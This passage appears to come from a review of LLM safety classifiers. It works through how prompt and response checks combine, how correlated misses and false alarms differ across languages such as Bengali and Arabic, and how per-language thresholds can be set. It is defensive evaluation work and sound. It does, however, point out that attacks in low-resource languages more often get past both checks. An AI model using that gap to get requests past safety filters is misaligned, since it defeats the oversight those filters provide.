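Suppose a prompt check and a reply check each miss 30% of attacks. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss at the first check doesn't change the chance of a miss at the second, then 9% of attacks get past both (30% × 30%). Otherwise, the share could be anything from 0% to 30%.

Differences between languages are enough to make two checks' errors correlated, even if the errors are independent within each language. If half the attacks are in English, where each check misses 10%, and half are in Bengali, where each misses 50%, then each check misses 30% overall. With independent errors within each language, 1% of the English attacks and 25% of the Bengali ones get past both checks. The overall rate is 13%, compared with 9% if the errors were independent across all attacks, and it is well below the 25% rate for Bengali.

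Atil and colleagues didn't combine their response classifier with a prompt check, so their results can't show how often both would miss the same attack. Xin and colleagues used Llama Guard for both checks in their English AutoDAN test. When Mistral was the target, the response check caught about 60% of what the prompt check had missed. That is a useful gain, but without the response check's miss rate on all the cases, we can't tell whether the two checks miss attacks independently.

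A second check can also add false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of safe exchanges, an operator that blocks anything either one flags will block between 2% and 4% of safe exchanges.

### Most flagged prompts can be harmless

In ordinary traffic, harmful prompts may be much rarer than the one in a hundred that would cut Llama Guard's precision to about 14%. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 2%. In 100,000 prompts, the counts would be:

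| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Of the 2,088 flagged prompts, 90 are harmful and 1,998 are harmless, so precision is about 4%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.3%.

This strengthens the case for sending flagged prompts to a second check, as Jain and colleagues suggested for their perplexity filter. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would also flag 81 of the harmful prompts and about 40 of the safe ones. Precision would rise to 67%, while recall would fall to 81%. Precision would rise less if both classifiers performed poorly in the same language, because the second would also flag many of the safe prompts that the first had wrongly flagged.

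### Languages with more false alarms

If the false positive rate were 10% in one language and everything else stayed the same, fewer than 1% of flagged prompts in that language would be harmful. Assuming independent errors, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts would have an 88% chance of having at least one blocked, compared with 33% at a false positive rate of 2%. Users of that language would get worse service without being any more likely to ask for something harmful.

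The overall false positive rate can be low even when the rate for one language is high. If a language makes up 1% of traffic and has a false positive rate of 20%, while every other language has a rate of 2%, the overall rate is only 2.2%.

Aegis-Defensive raises false alarms in low-resource languages, and even Sentra-Guard reports a higher false positive rate for Arabic prompts (1.5%) than for English ones (0.8%) with GPT-4o as the target. English prompts can also trigger more false alarms than Arabic ones. In one test with the full codebook, Alanova and colleagues' filter flagged 80% of safe English prompts and 46% of Google-translated Arabic ones, probably because English prompts match an English codebook more closely.

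Setting a separate threshold for each language can make the false positive rates more equal. On that test set, the filter needed a threshold of 0.79 in English and 0.73 or 0.74 in Arabic to keep false positives near 1%. Separate thresholds help much less where the scores of harmful and safe prompts overlap. To set them, the operator needs a good sample of harmless prompts from speakers of each language, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The operator would also have to decide which threshold applies to a code-switched prompt, since it has no single language.
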